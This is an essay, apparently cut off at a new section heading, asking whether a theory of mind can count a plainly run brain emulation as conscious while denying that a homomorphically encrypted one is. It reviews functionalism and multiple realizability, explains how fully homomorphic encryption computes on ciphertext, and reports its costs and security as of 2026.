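# Multiple realizability and encrypted minds: can a theory of consciousness accept digital computers but reject encrypted computation?

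## The question and the ideas it rests on

A brain emulation is a program that reproduces a particular brain's processing in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any computation to be run on encrypted data without decrypting it. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but a method that works for any computation would work for an emulation too. An operator could encrypt the emulated brain's starting state, together with everything the emulated person will see and hear, and have a computer run the emulation on the encrypted data. Anyone with the secret key, the number needed to decrypt the data, could read the results and find a record of somebody reasoning, chatting and getting bored. To everyone else, the computer's memory would look like random bits at every step.

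Whether an encrypted emulation is conscious is hardest to answer for people who already think that an ordinary computer running the same emulation unencrypted could be conscious. The decrypted answers are the same in both cases, so these people seem to have little room to deny that the encrypted emulation could be conscious too, but some will still want to deny it. Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, named this position picky quasi-functionalism in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025). Whether anyone can hold it with good reason depends on why people thought ordinary computers could have minds in the first place.

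### Functionalism and multiple realizability

In the 1960s some materialists, including J. J. C. Smart, held that pain is a state of the brain. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Hilary Putnam proposed that it is a functional state of the whole organism. This was an early statement of functionalism, the view that what kind of mental state something is depends on its causal role (its causes and effects), not on the material that plays the role.

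Putnam took his notion of a role from the theory of computation. A machine table lists, for every state of a machine and every input, what the machine puts out and which state it enters next. Ned Block (1978), in *Troubles with Functionalism*, gives a toy example, a machine that sells Coke for ten cents:

| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to S2 | A Coke; go to S1 |
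| Dime | A Coke; stay in S1 | A Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

The table defines S1 and S2 only by their relations to the coins, the drinks and each other. S2, for example, amounts to "five cents already paid". The states could be gear positions, voltages or, as Block remarks, something nonphysical. Functionalists claim that a person satisfies a vastly larger table, and that having a mind consists in satisfying it. They don't claim that a Coke machine has desires.

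In Putnam's version, the transitions have probabilities, and sensory inputs and motor outputs replace the coins and drinks. Putnam proposed that anything that can feel pain satisfies a suitable kind of table, and that it is in pain when its inputs include certain signals, roughly those from damage detectors, to which it gives a strongly negative value. He added that no creature that feels pain divides into parts that separately satisfy tables of that kind, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single sufferer. He also conceded that everything is an automaton under some description. This concession matters more for an encrypted computer than for the Coke machine, because people may well disagree about which description of the encrypted computer is the right one.

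Putnam argued that the brain-state theory requires too much to be plausible. Its defender has to find a physical-chemical state that occurs in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, would also occur in any extraterrestrial in pain, and could not occur in the brain of anything unable to feel pain. The defender then has to do the same for hunger and every other psychological state. The theory would be false if even one psychological predicate applied to both mammals and octopuses but corresponded to a different physical-chemical state in each. The defender could always count "this state or that one" as a single physical state, but Putnam saw no need to take such an ad hoc move seriously.

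The question rests on multiple realizability, the claim that one kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems. Block and Fodor (1972) give three arguments for it in *What Psychological States are Not*. First, brains are flexible, so a right-handed child with an early brain injury may come to process language in the right hemisphere. Second, evolution often reaches similar results by different physiological routes, and may have done so with minds. Third, if psychological terms can apply to artifacts, then for any link between mind and body that holds in an organism, someone could probably build a machine with the same psychology in which that link doesn't hold. Only the third argument involves computers, and it won't persuade anyone who doubts that artifacts can have a psychology.

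Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that this situation is normal outside physics. His example was Gresham's law, the economic generalization that bad money drives out good. Some monetary exchanges involve strings of wampum, some involve dollar bills and some involve signing a check. No useful physical description covers them all, but that doesn't count against the generalization. Fodor thought psychology probably works the same way, since equivalent automata "can be made out of practically anything". The memory of an encrypted computer bears no obvious physical resemblance to the memory of an ordinary one running the same emulation, but neither does wampum to a check. A theorist who rejects the encrypted computer only because of this physical difference gives up the argument for accepting the ordinary one.

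Multiple realizability is the thesis that many physical kinds can realize the same mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* entry uses pain as an example: brain states realize it in earthly mammals, electronic states in "properly programmed digital computers", and green slime states in extraterrestrials. The thesis doesn't imply that every system with the right organization realizes the mental state, so one can consistently accept multiple realizability and reject a particular candidate.

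The octopus example also supports functionalism less than it seems to. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, a critical essay, grants that octopus pain and human pain belong to one type at a coarse level of description, but asks how anyone knows that they feel the same. Answering that they play the same role in the animal assumes the functionalism that the example was supposed to support. This objection seems right about feelings. The example is a stronger argument against tying minds to one material than for the claim that organization is enough.

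### From causal roles to programs

A causal role can involve many things, including the release of a particular hormone. Computational functionalism is narrower, holding that only computational roles matter and that running the right program is enough for consciousness. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, describes the view as the claim that mentality is computation, and notes that it is in principle even more favorable to machine consciousness than functionalism in general. Some definitions also make running the right program necessary, but the encrypted case depends only on whether it is sufficient.

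If it is, a picky theorist can resist in two ways. The first is to deny that the encrypted computer runs the emulation, and say that it runs a different program, which manipulates ciphertext (encrypted data). The second is to accept that it runs the emulation but deny that this is enough for consciousness, which means giving up computational functionalism, at least in its plain form. The "quasi" in Taylor's label fits the second option better.

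Computational functionalists do not have to keep Putnam's exact account, and Block and Fodor gave good reasons not to. An automaton is in only one machine-table state at a time, whereas a person can think one thing while feeling another. If your likeliest response to a stubbed toe is "damn" and mine is "darn", a strict reading of Putnam's account treats our pains as different kinds of state. A machine table is also finite, while there seems to be no end to the things a person could believe. Block and Fodor suggested a looser notion, the computational state, which is any state that can be characterized by a machine's inputs, outputs and table states, such as having just proved a certain theorem. They left open whether functional organization determines how things feel. For all anyone knew, two states might have the same causes and effects even though only one of them felt like anything.

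A blunter objection to computational views of consciousness is that a computer model of a hurricane gets nobody wet, so why should a model of a mind be conscious? Schwitzgebel reports the defender's reply that minds, unlike hurricanes, are essentially computational. That reply restates the view more than it argues for it. But anyone who accepts that the ordinary emulation is conscious has already set this objection aside, and cannot raise it against the encrypted emulation without explaining what relevant difference encryption makes.

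### Too liberal or too chauvinist

Block calls a theory of mind liberal if it implies that something has mental properties it lacks, and chauvinist if it implies that something lacks mental properties it has. Functionalists had accused the brain-state theory of chauvinism toward creatures that have minds but no brains. Block argued that functionalists cannot avoid one fault without committing the other.

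To show the liberal side, Block imagines an artificial human body controlled by the people of China, who then numbered a billion. Each person has a two-way radio and carries out one small entry in a machine table that describes you, while satellites display the current state to everyone. For an hour the whole system is functionally equivalent to you. If the simple version of functionalism is true, the system then has your mental states, including your aches. Block thinks there is at least a serious doubt that it feels anything. This doubt doesn't rest only on the system's oddity, since a brain also seems an odd place for feelings. We know that brains can have experiences because we have brains, but the best explanation of the China system's winces is that somebody designed it to copy ours.

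One can tighten the theory by requiring a match with human psychology as science describes it, including how we store memories and draw inferences. The theory then implies that Martians who enjoy our films and read our journals have no thoughts or enjoyments if their minds work on different design principles. Block calls this crude human chauvinism.

Inputs and outputs raise the same dilemma. If the theory specifies them physically, as arm movements and light on the retina, it excludes snakes, which have no arms, and creatures we can imagine that communicate by magnetic fields. If it allows inputs and outputs of any kind, it could attribute mental states to an economy. A rich enough sheik could manipulate the economy of Bolivia to make it functionally equivalent to himself, with something like the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments playing the role of one of his mental states.

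In the older literature, the closest case to the encrypted computer is Block's example of the economy of Bolivia. In both cases, the rule that matches physical states to mental ones (the decoding map, in the computer's case) looks strange. Block assumes that the economy could not have mental states and concludes that any theory on which it could is too liberal. He does not say that the strangeness of the mapping is what rules it out, so his example gives limited support to a theorist who hopes to reject encrypted computation on the same grounds. That theorist would need a separate argument that strangeness matters, and would have to explain why it doesn't also rule out the ordinary computer, whose memory is also hard to interpret. Block presents the dilemma as a matter of burden of proof, which leaves room for a theory that is neither too liberal nor too restrictive.

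Picky quasi-functionalism is an attempt at a middle position, more permissive than any view that restricts minds to brains and stricter than a computational functionalism that attributes a mind to the encrypted computer. Its critics will call it chauvinist, and its defenders will call the alternative liberal. But as Block defines these words, calling a view by either name already means calling it mistaken, so neither label can settle whether the encrypted computer has a mind.

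### Where the encrypted case comes from

Craig Gentry discovered the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, and a couple of years later Andy Drucker, then a student of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, saw that it raised a question for the philosophy of mind. Suppose someone encrypts a simulation of your brain, runs it while it is still encrypted, and hides the only copy of the key in another galaxy. Does the computation produce your consciousness? Aaronson (2014) described the thought experiment and credited Drucker in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a talk for a physics workshop.

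Aaronson grouped this with older puzzles about what a computation must do to count as conscious. In one, each person on Earth simulates one of your neurons by passing slips of paper. In another, a lookup table larger than the observable universe stores your response to every possible sequence of stimuli. Aaronson was unhappy with the obvious answers. One is that any computation of the right complexity is conscious wherever it occurs. The other, from the philosopher John Searle, is that brains have special causal powers, but Aaronson wants to know what those powers consist of.

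*On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, a later post by Aaronson, restates Drucker's case more exactly. Nobody in our galaxy could efficiently distinguish the program's state at any moment from uniformly random bits, where "efficiently" means in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. The post also describes a variant by the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public encryption key, but not the decryption key. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the upload, and runs it on the encrypted emails. If the encrypted Alice is conscious, she is reading the emails in unencrypted form, but getting their contents out to the rest of us would take exponential time. Aaronson concluded that the question had become which physical systems count as Alice, rather than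 what physics can compute.

Taylor credits the thought experiment to Aaronson but makes one important change by starting with the key close by. In Drucker's version, someone might deny that the computation is conscious because the key is out of reach, which makes the computation useless to anyone around it. That reason doesn't apply when the key is on the same desk. Doubting Drucker's galaxy case therefore doesn't by itself make someone picky in Taylor's sense.

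### What Taylor assumes, and what she names

Her argument has eleven numbered steps, and the first six are the assumptions that give rise to the question. She assumes that a completed physics, at least as an ideal, describes the possible physical states of the universe (step 1), and that mental states, above all beliefs, exist (step 2). Physical and mental states are aspects of one reality, and the state of that reality fixes both (step 3). Each physical state comes with exactly one mental state (step 4). A digital computer running a suitable program, such as a brain emulation, can be conscious (step 5). Fully homomorphic encryption can be secure against all the computing power that physics makes available, including quantum computers (step 6). Nobody has proved step 6, though cryptographers generally believe it.

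Step 4 is natural supervenience, an idea Taylor adapts from the philosopher David Chalmers. Each state of reality *r* has a corresponding physical state *f*(*r*) and mental state *g*(*r*). Natural supervenience is the condition that there is no mental difference without a physical one, so if *f*(*r*₁) = *f*(*r*₂), then *g*(*r*₁) = *g*(*r*₂). It follows that there is a function *h* from physical states to mental states with *h*(*f*(*r*)) = *g*(*r*). Taylor doesn't claim that the physical state causes the mental one, or that anybody could calculate *h* in a reasonable time.

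The picky view is compatible with natural supervenience. An ordinary computer and an encrypted one are in different physical states, so *h* can assign them different mental states. Ruling out the picky view would require a stronger assumption, such as that *h* depends only on which program is running. Natural supervenience does require any mental difference between the two machines to come from a physical difference, which rules out explaining it by a soul or a signal from elsewhere that reaches only one of them.

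In step 7 Taylor assumes that if a digital computer is conscious, encrypting its computation leaves it conscious, so long as the key is nearby. Each of her first ten steps ends with a note on how one might reject it, and the note to step 7 names "Picky quasi-functionalism". She defines this only as accepting enough multiple realizability for digital computers to be conscious, but too little for homomorphically encrypted ones, "even if the decryption key is right there". She does not adopt this view herself. After arguing in steps 8 to 11 about distant and destroyed keys and what they imply for physics, she thinks an encrypted computation with no key anywhere is probably conscious.

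In a reply under the post, Taylor explains that she is mainly talking about beliefs, and uses the word "consciousness" because earlier discussions did. Somebody could therefore grant that the encrypted emulation believes there is a wall behind it but deny that it feels anything. That is a weaker position than denying that it has a mind at all, and Taylor's argument would mostly still apply, because it depends on what the encrypted mind knows.

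People who think no digital computer could be conscious reject step 5, so they never reach step 7, and encryption adds no new problem for them. Schwitzgebel lists the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith, Block and Searle among those who regard AI consciousness as remote if it is possible at all, several of them because they suspect that biology matters. The essay against computational functionalism points out that consciousness might not be computation and yet accompany it, because the same machines tend to have both. Someone with that view could accept that ordinary computers can be conscious but wonder whether encryption preserves the computation without what usually accompanies it. This may be the most natural starting point for a picky theory, though it still needs an account of what accompanies the computation.

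### What a picky theory must deliver

A picky theory has to accept the plain computer. This is harder than it sounds, because a condition strict enough to exclude ciphertext may also exclude much ordinary computing. The theory also has to reject the encrypted computer even when the key is available, since a theory that rejects it only when the key is missing does not challenge Taylor's step 7. Finally, it has to give a reason for treating the two computers differently that was not invented just for that purpose.

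Putnam's clause about the bees is a cautionary example of this last point. Block called it an ad hoc device for stipulating counterexamples away, and then showed that it fails even if it is narrowed to deny pain only to systems in which parts with minds of their own play a crucial role. In his example, people far smaller than an electron fly tiny ships in formation to mimic our elementary particles. You move to their part of the universe, eat the food and breathe the air, and after a few years most of your body consists of their ships. Your synapses work as they always did. Under the narrowed clause you can no longer feel pain, because your body now depends on parts that have minds, but Block thinks, surely correctly, that you could feel it as well as ever.

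Adding the clause "and the computation is not homomorphically encrypted" would classify both computers as the picky theorist wants, but it would be about as useful as the clause about the bees. A better condition would identify something that plausibly matters to having a mind, and would yield believable results for machines its author had not considered.

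## What encryption changes in a computation and what it leaves the same

A theorist who accepts digital computers but rejects encrypted computation needs a real difference between plain and encrypted computation. There are many, but some come from rewriting the program into a form that encryption can handle, and would exist even if nothing were encrypted. To separate these from the differences that encryption itself causes, we have to follow what happens to a single bit.

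Older encryption systems already allowed a little computing on ciphertext. The slides of *A Survey of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* give RSA and Paillier as examples. Multiplying two RSA ciphertexts produces a ciphertext of the product of the two messages, while multiplying two Paillier ciphertexts produces a ciphertext of their sum. General computation needs both addition and multiplication. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested in 1978 that one scheme might offer both, but they could not find a secure one. Gentry published the first secure scheme that did in 2009, in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices*.

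### Computing on encrypted bits

Gentry's first scheme takes some algebra to follow, but as van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues showed in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers* (2009), ordinary whole numbers are enough. The secret key is an odd number *p*. To encrypt a bit *m*, which is 0 or 1, the operator picks a small random number *e*, the noise, and a large random number *r*, the multiplier, and computes

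*c* = *m* + 2*e* + *pr*.

To decrypt, the operator divides *c* by *p*, then divides the remainder by 2 and keeps the new remainder. The first division removes *pr* and leaves the noise term, *m* + 2*e*. The second removes 2*e* and leaves *m*.

Suppose the key is 101. Here are two encryptions of 1, and what happens when a machine adds and multiplies them:

| Operation | Ciphertext | Noise term | Decrypts to |
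|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt 1 with noise 3, multiplier 7 | 714 | 7 | 1 |
| Encrypt 1 with noise 2, multiplier 5 | 510 | 5 | 1 |
| Add them | 1,224 | 12 | 0 |
| Multiply them | 364,140 | 35 | 1 |
| Multiply the product by 510 again | 185,711,400 | 175 | 0 (wrong) |

Adding two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the XOR of their bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Multiplying them gives an encryption of the AND, which is 1 when both are 1. Adding 1 to a ciphertext flips its bit. For example, 714 decrypts to 1, but 715 has noise term 8 and decrypts to 0. Engineers can build any digital circuit from these gates, and the machine running the circuit never uses the secret key, 101.

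A program with a fixed maximum running time can be written as a circuit. Gentry notes in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* that a computation of *T* steps on a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) needs at most about *T* log *T* gates. For a brain emulation, the circuit would take the brain's current state and a moment of sensory input, and produce the next state and a moment of behavior. The machine would then feed the new state back in. Wegloop and Vach describe this loop in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* and note that it allows a continuing conversation with the emulated person. They use a simplified scheme without noise, mainly because they want one ciphertext to have two readings under two keys.

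Without the noise, the scheme is easy to break because every encryption of 0 is an exact multiple of the key. An attacker with two of them, such as 707 and 505, can use Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor to recover the key, 101, almost at once. With noise, the attacker has only near-multiples of the key. Van Dijk and colleagues base the security of their scheme on the problem of finding a common divisor from near-multiples, which seems to be hard when the numbers are large enough. The numbers in the table are too small, since Euclid's method applied to 714 and 510 returns 102, one away from the key.

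### Noise, bootstrapping and the evaluation key

In the last row of the table, noise makes decryption fail. Multiplying ciphertexts multiplies their noise terms, and 7 × 5 × 5 = 175, which is larger than the key, 101. Dividing by the key therefore removes an extra copy of it and leaves 74. Because the key is odd, this turns an odd number into an even one, and the answer comes out as 0 instead of 1. Once the noise term exceeds this limit, a result is correct only by luck. For example, one more multiplication by 510 brings the noise term to 875. The division then removes eight copies of the key, which leaves an odd number, so the answer happens to be right again.

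A larger key postpones the problem. Gentry suggests noise terms of λ bits, a key of λ² bits and a multiplier of λ⁵ bits, where λ is a security parameter that the operator raises to make the scheme harder to break. Multiplying about λ fresh ciphertexts then reaches the limit. This is enough for a keyword search, but an emulated brain that runs for years would exceed any limit fixed in advance.

Decrypting a ciphertext and encrypting it afresh would remove the accumulated noise, but the machine would then need the secret key. Gentry's solution, which he called bootstrapping, is to have the machine carry out the decryption under encryption:

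1. The operator encrypts each bit of the secret key and gives the resulting ciphertexts to the machine. They form the main part of the evaluation key.
2. When a ciphertext becomes too noisy, the machine feeds its digits into the decryption circuit, the circuit that would recover the hidden bit if it also had the secret key.
3. In place of the secret key, the machine supplies the encrypted key bits, and it evaluates every gate homomorphically.
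4. Ordinary decryption would output the bit *m*. Decryption under encryption outputs a new ciphertext of *m*, whose noise depends on the size and shape of the decryption circuit and not on how noisy the old ciphertext was.

This works only if the scheme can evaluate its own decryption circuit and at least one further gate before the noise becomes too large. The basic integer scheme cannot quite do this, because dividing by *p* involves multiplying very long numbers. Its designers therefore publish a list of numbers, a secret few of which add up to 1/*p*. Decryption then becomes a sum short enough for the scheme to handle, but the scheme's security now depends on a second assumption, that nobody can efficiently work out which numbers those are.

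The simplest arrangement encrypts the secret key under itself. For most schemes, nobody knows of an attack that exploits this, but proving it safe is difficult. A cautious operator can instead use a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next, but must decide the chain's length beforehand.

With bootstrapping, the computer contains the secret key in encrypted form and uses it constantly, even in Drucker's case, where the only readable copy is in another galaxy. Given unlimited time, someone could recover the key by trying every possible key against the public data. But the machine never holds the key, or any bit of the emulated brain, in readable form.

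### The form that secure schemes use

Most homomorphic encryption in use today rests on a problem called learning with errors (LWE). The secret key is now a list of numbers **s**, and all arithmetic is modulo some number *q*, so that totals wrap around after *q* − 1 as hours do on a clock. To encrypt *m*, the operator picks a random list **a** of the same length and a small error *e*, and computes

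*b* = **a** · **s** + 2*e* + *m* (mod *q*),

where **a** · **s** means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The ciphertext is **a** together with *b*. Whoever has **s** can subtract **a** · **s** from *b* and read off the bit as before.

For instance, with *q* = 101, **s** = (3, 8) and **a** = (20, 47), **a** · **s** is 436, which wraps around to 32. Encrypting 1 with error 3 adds 7, so the ciphertext is (20, 47, 39). Without the errors, an attacker could use a few ciphertexts of known bits to set up linear equations and solve for **s**. The errors spoil this method because each step combines and enlarges them. Adding two LWE ciphertexts is still simple, but multiplying them takes more work and requires additional encrypted data about **s**, which the operator includes in the evaluation key.

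Encryption also has to be random. If 1 always had the same ciphertext, anyone with the public encryption key could encrypt a 0 and a 1, compare the results with the computer's memory, and read the whole brain state. The standard requirement is semantic security, which means that an attacker who chooses two messages and receives a ciphertext of one of them cannot efficiently guess which one it contains noticeably better than chance. No deterministic scheme can meet this requirement. Van Dam, Hallgren and Ip had shown by 2002 that a quantum computer could break any deterministic fully homomorphic scheme, as Aaronson recounts in *My long, complexity-theoretic journey*. Their result does not apply to Gentry's scheme, because its encryption is random.

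A bit therefore has a huge number of ciphertexts. In the toy scheme, noise from 0 to 3 and multipliers from 1 to 10 give forty ciphertexts of 1. With Gentry's suggested sizes and λ = 128, each ciphertext is about 34 billion bits (four gigabytes) long, and around 2 to the power of 34 billion ciphertexts stand for the same bit. LWE ciphertexts are much smaller. If **a** has 700 entries of 32 bits each, a ciphertext takes up less than three kilobytes, but there are still 2 to the power of 22,400 choices of **a** for each bit. In an ordinary memory cell, a range of voltages also counts as a 1, but an engineer can describe that range in a line, whereas nobody without the key has a short description of the set of numbers that count as 1.

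### Who does the computing

Gentry describes a trivial way to "compute" on ciphertexts in which the machine does none of the program's computation. It attaches a description of the program to the encrypted inputs and returns both to the owner, who decrypts the inputs and runs the program to get the correct answers. A skeptic might suspect that all encrypted computation works this way, with the computer only shuffling data and the real computation happening when someone uses the key.

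The definition of fully homomorphic encryption requires compact ciphertexts, which rules out schemes that leave the computation to the decryption step. However complicated the computation, the ciphertext it outputs must be no larger than a fresh one and take no longer to decrypt. Decrypting one bit of an emulated person's speech therefore takes as much work after an emulated century as after an emulated second, so the decryption did not produce the century's worth of thought.

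Storing an encrypted brain state on a disk is different from running an emulation on encrypted data. Standard disk encryption provides no useful way to compute on the file, so anyone who wants to run the emulation must first decrypt it, and an ordinary computation then takes place in readable memory. A functionalist has no reason to think the stored file has a mind, because a file on a disk computes nothing, whether or not it is encrypted. Intuitions about encrypted files are therefore a poor guide to a computer running an emulation on ciphertext.

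### What stays secret

In the usual arrangement, the circuit is public and only the data are secret. The machine needs instructions for which ciphertexts to add or multiply, so anyone watching it can learn the complete wiring, the number of gates and how long everything takes, but not the bits on the wires.

How much an onlooker can learn about an emulated brain from the circuit depends on what the programmers treat as data. If they build one person's neural connections into the circuit, an onlooker can study that person's brain structure but can't tell what the person is thinking. If the circuit contains only general equations for neurons, and the connections are part of the encrypted data, an onlooker can tell that the computer is emulating a brain and how large that brain could be, but not whose brain it is.

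An operator can also hide the program by using a universal circuit, which takes a description of another circuit and that circuit's data as input, then computes that circuit's output. If the operator encrypts the description too, an observer can see that the machine is running a universal circuit but not which program it is running. In Aaronson's version of Gottesman's case, Alice encrypts the program that simulates her brain before running it on the already encrypted emails. The size of the universal circuit is still public, and it limits how large the hidden program can be.

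In the usual arrangement the circuit is public, so anyone who inspects the machine can see that its operations follow the wiring of a brain emulator gate by gate. They cannot see this when the program is hidden and run on a universal circuit. A theorist who claims that an encrypted computer runs a different program because the program is unrecognizable therefore has an argument only about the universal circuit, and needs another one for the usual arrangement.

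### Why an encrypted program cannot branch

When running an ordinary program, a processor constantly tests conditions, runs the instructions that match the result, and skips the alternatives. An encrypted computer cannot do this when the condition depends on secret data, because it holds the condition only as a ciphertext. If the instructions it ran varied with the hidden bit, anyone watching would learn that bit.

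Programmers therefore have the machine compute both branches and combine them. If *b* is the condition, *x* the result of the first branch and *y* the result of the second, the machine computes *bx* + (1 − *b*)*y*, which equals *x* when *b* is 1 and *y* when *b* is 0. The machine does the same operations either way, and the unwanted result disappears because the machine multiplies it by an encryption of 0.

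A loop that would normally stop when it found an answer must also run for a fixed maximum number of rounds, and the same selection trick keeps the answer unchanged once it is found. An ordinary computer can search a sorted list of a million items in about twenty steps, but under encryption it must process the whole list, because skipping an item would reveal that the item didn't matter. Gentry notes that an owner willing to reveal that the relevant files are in a certain 1% of the data can cut the work by a factor of 100. Outputs also need a fixed length, so shorter ones are padded.

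Some of these changes look relevant to consciousness. An efficient brain emulator might update only the neurons that receive a signal at a given moment, but an encrypted one has to update all of them because encryption hides which ones are active. The encrypted emulator also computes branches that the emulated brain never takes, then discards the results. In an emulator built from equations for neurons, these branches are mostly small, such as what a neuron would have done had it fired. But an encrypted program that chose between two whole trains of thought would compute both, and someone might worry that the discarded one was also experienced.

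But the doubled branches, padded loops and silent neurons don't come from the ciphertext itself. Anyone can run the same circuit, with all of these features, in plaintext (readable data), and programmers sometimes write ordinary software this way to prevent its timing from revealing secrets. A fair test therefore compares the encrypted circuit with the same circuit in plaintext, not with the original program. Somebody who accepts the original program but objects to the discarded branches has to reject the plaintext circuit too, so their objection, which may be defensible, is to how the computation is structured rather than to encryption.

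The plaintext and encrypted circuits match closely. For each wire in the plaintext circuit, the encrypted circuit has a ciphertext that decrypts to the bit on that wire, and for each gate it has a block of arithmetic that turns the input ciphertexts into the output ciphertext. Practical schemes often put several bits into one ciphertext, so the match may be between groups of wires and gates rather than individual ones.

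Encryption does change how the physical states depend on one another. In plaintext, if one input to an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is. In the toy scheme, 305 is an encryption of 0. Multiplying it by 714, an encryption of 1, gives 217,770, and multiplying it by itself gives 93,025. Both products decrypt to 0, but they are different numbers, and everything the machine computes from them will differ too. The encrypted computer's memory therefore still depends on the other input, which would have had no effect on the plaintext circuit's output. A theorist who cares about causal structure, and not just about the decrypted bits, can point to this as a real difference between the two computations.

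### What encrypted computation costs in 2026

Most of the extra computation comes from bootstrapping. In TFHE, a widely used scheme based on LWE, each bootstrap can apply a function to the data while removing noise, so a calculation is largely a long chain of bootstraps. Zama's *Reaching 1,000 confidential ERC-7984 transfers per second on GPU* reports speeds for the 2026 version of the company's TFHE software. One H100, a graphics chip common in data centers, performs 47,900 bootstraps per second, and eight perform 383,200. Each bootstrap takes about 3.9 milliseconds from start to finish, so the chip reaches its rate by running many at once.

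Other configurations bootstrap faster. Zama's *Bootstrapping TFHE ciphertexts in less than one millisecond* reports a time of under a millisecond on graphics chips, down from 53 milliseconds for the company's first version on an ordinary processor. These figures are for four-bit messages, with a chance of error of about 1 in 2¹²⁸, so for practical purposes the decrypted result always matches the plaintext result.

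Specialized chips may run encrypted computations much faster. *A Scalable Architecture for Efficient Multi-bit Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes a design called Taurus that is up to 2,600 times faster than an ordinary processor and up to 1,200 times faster than a graphics chip. It was the first such accelerator to run GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on encrypted data. But in *Accelerating TFHE*, Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026) still call performance a critical bottleneck for machine learning on encrypted data, and they attribute much of the problem to multiplication.

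A brain is much larger than GPT-2. Even if an emulation needed only one bootstrap per synapse for each time step, one H100 running at Zama's rate would take about 66 years to complete a single step for 10¹⁴ synapses. More chips would help up to a point, but some operations have to wait for the results of others. If each step involved a chain of 1,000 bootstraps and represented a millisecond of brain activity, then at 3.9 milliseconds per bootstrap the emulation would run almost 4,000 times slower than a brain, no matter how many chips it used.

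Encrypted emulation is possible in principle but not in practice, and an encrypted person would live much more slowly than the rest of us. I doubt this does much to help a theorist who accepts plain emulations but rejects encrypted ones. An operator could slow a plain emulation by the same factor by pausing it between steps, and few people who accept plain emulations would say that the pauses remove the mind.

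### How safe the encryption is

When the key is nearby, the security of the encryption makes little difference. It matters once the key is far away or destroyed, because Taylor's sixth assumption is that no physically possible computer could decrypt the computation without the key. In late November 2026, the case for this assumption became weaker for some encryption schemes.

LWE is one of a family of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Plain LWE uses lattices with no special structure, but most practical schemes save time and memory by using structured versions called Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, which build the lattice out of polynomials. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its AI models, that solves some of these structured problems much faster than anyone had thought possible. Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can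 Be Told* that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers, but that plain LWE still does.

*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), written by a group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, gives the details. For polynomials of degree *n* and a fixed number of structured components (the rank), the running time is *n* to a power proportional to log *n*. This is quasi-polynomial, which is slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Aaronson's later update, which adds that the time also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank. The damage may therefore depend on whether someone can reduce that growth.

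Nobody can use the attack today. CIRG estimates that using it to break even the smallest versions of the current US standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, more than older attacks need. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack's advantage appears only at extremely large degrees, whereas the standards use 256, 512 or 1,024. Homomorphic schemes often use degrees in the thousands or tens of thousands, so estimates for the standards don't directly apply to them.

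Some schemes are more exposed than others. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, considers the efficient schemes BFV and CKKS affected, but not GSW, which is much slower and based on plain LWE. TFHE also encrypts its data with plain LWE, but its evaluation key normally relies on the ring version, so it is exposed too.

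The slower scheme is enough for the thought experiment. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for them. Even a structured scheme might remain secure if the operator accepted enormous ciphertexts. If an attack took exactly *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps, a degree *n* of about a million would require about 2⁴⁰⁰ steps.

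A more general threat is that P might equal NP, meaning that whenever a computer can efficiently check a solution, it can also efficiently find one. Because anyone can efficiently check a guessed key against the public data, there would then be an efficient way to find the key. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) still described the question as open in late November. That month, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof, found by its model Claude, of Valiant's conjecture, the algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that this does not settle the original question.

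Proving that P and NP differ would not prove that encryption is safe. Hard problems might exist even if no one could generate hard instances together with their solutions, which making a key requires. The sixth assumption is still a reasonable bet for plain LWE, but it is a riskier one for the faster schemes than it was when Taylor made it.

### Preserved and altered

The table compares the encrypted circuit with the same circuit run in plaintext.

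| Feature | Preserved? | Under encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Yes | The outputs match once someone decrypts them |
| Wiring of the circuit | Yes | Each gate becomes a block of arithmetic |
| Bit on each wire | Yes, through the key | A ciphertext decrypts to that bit, except for extremely rare errors |
| Doubled branches and fixed loops | Yes | The plaintext circuit has them too |
| Physical form of a bit | No | A vast number of ciphertexts stand for the same bit |
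| Dependence between physical states | In part | Ciphertexts also carry differences that the plaintext gates would erase |
| Readability | No | Nobody is known to be able to read the data efficiently without the key |
| Supporting processes | No | The machine keeps refreshing ciphertexts with the evaluation key |
| Speed and memory | No | The machine needs vastly more of both time and storage |

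## Does an encrypted computer run the program it encrypts?

Someone who accepts plain emulations but rejects encrypted ones can say that the encrypted computer never runs the emulation. On this account, the computer multiplies enormous numbers, and an emulated person appears only when somebody with the key interprets the results. Whether this is right depends on what it takes for a physical object to run a program, which philosophers call implementation. Computational functionalists need an account of implementation anyway, because if every object runs every program, their theory implies that every object has every kind of mind.

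### How to make a rock run any program

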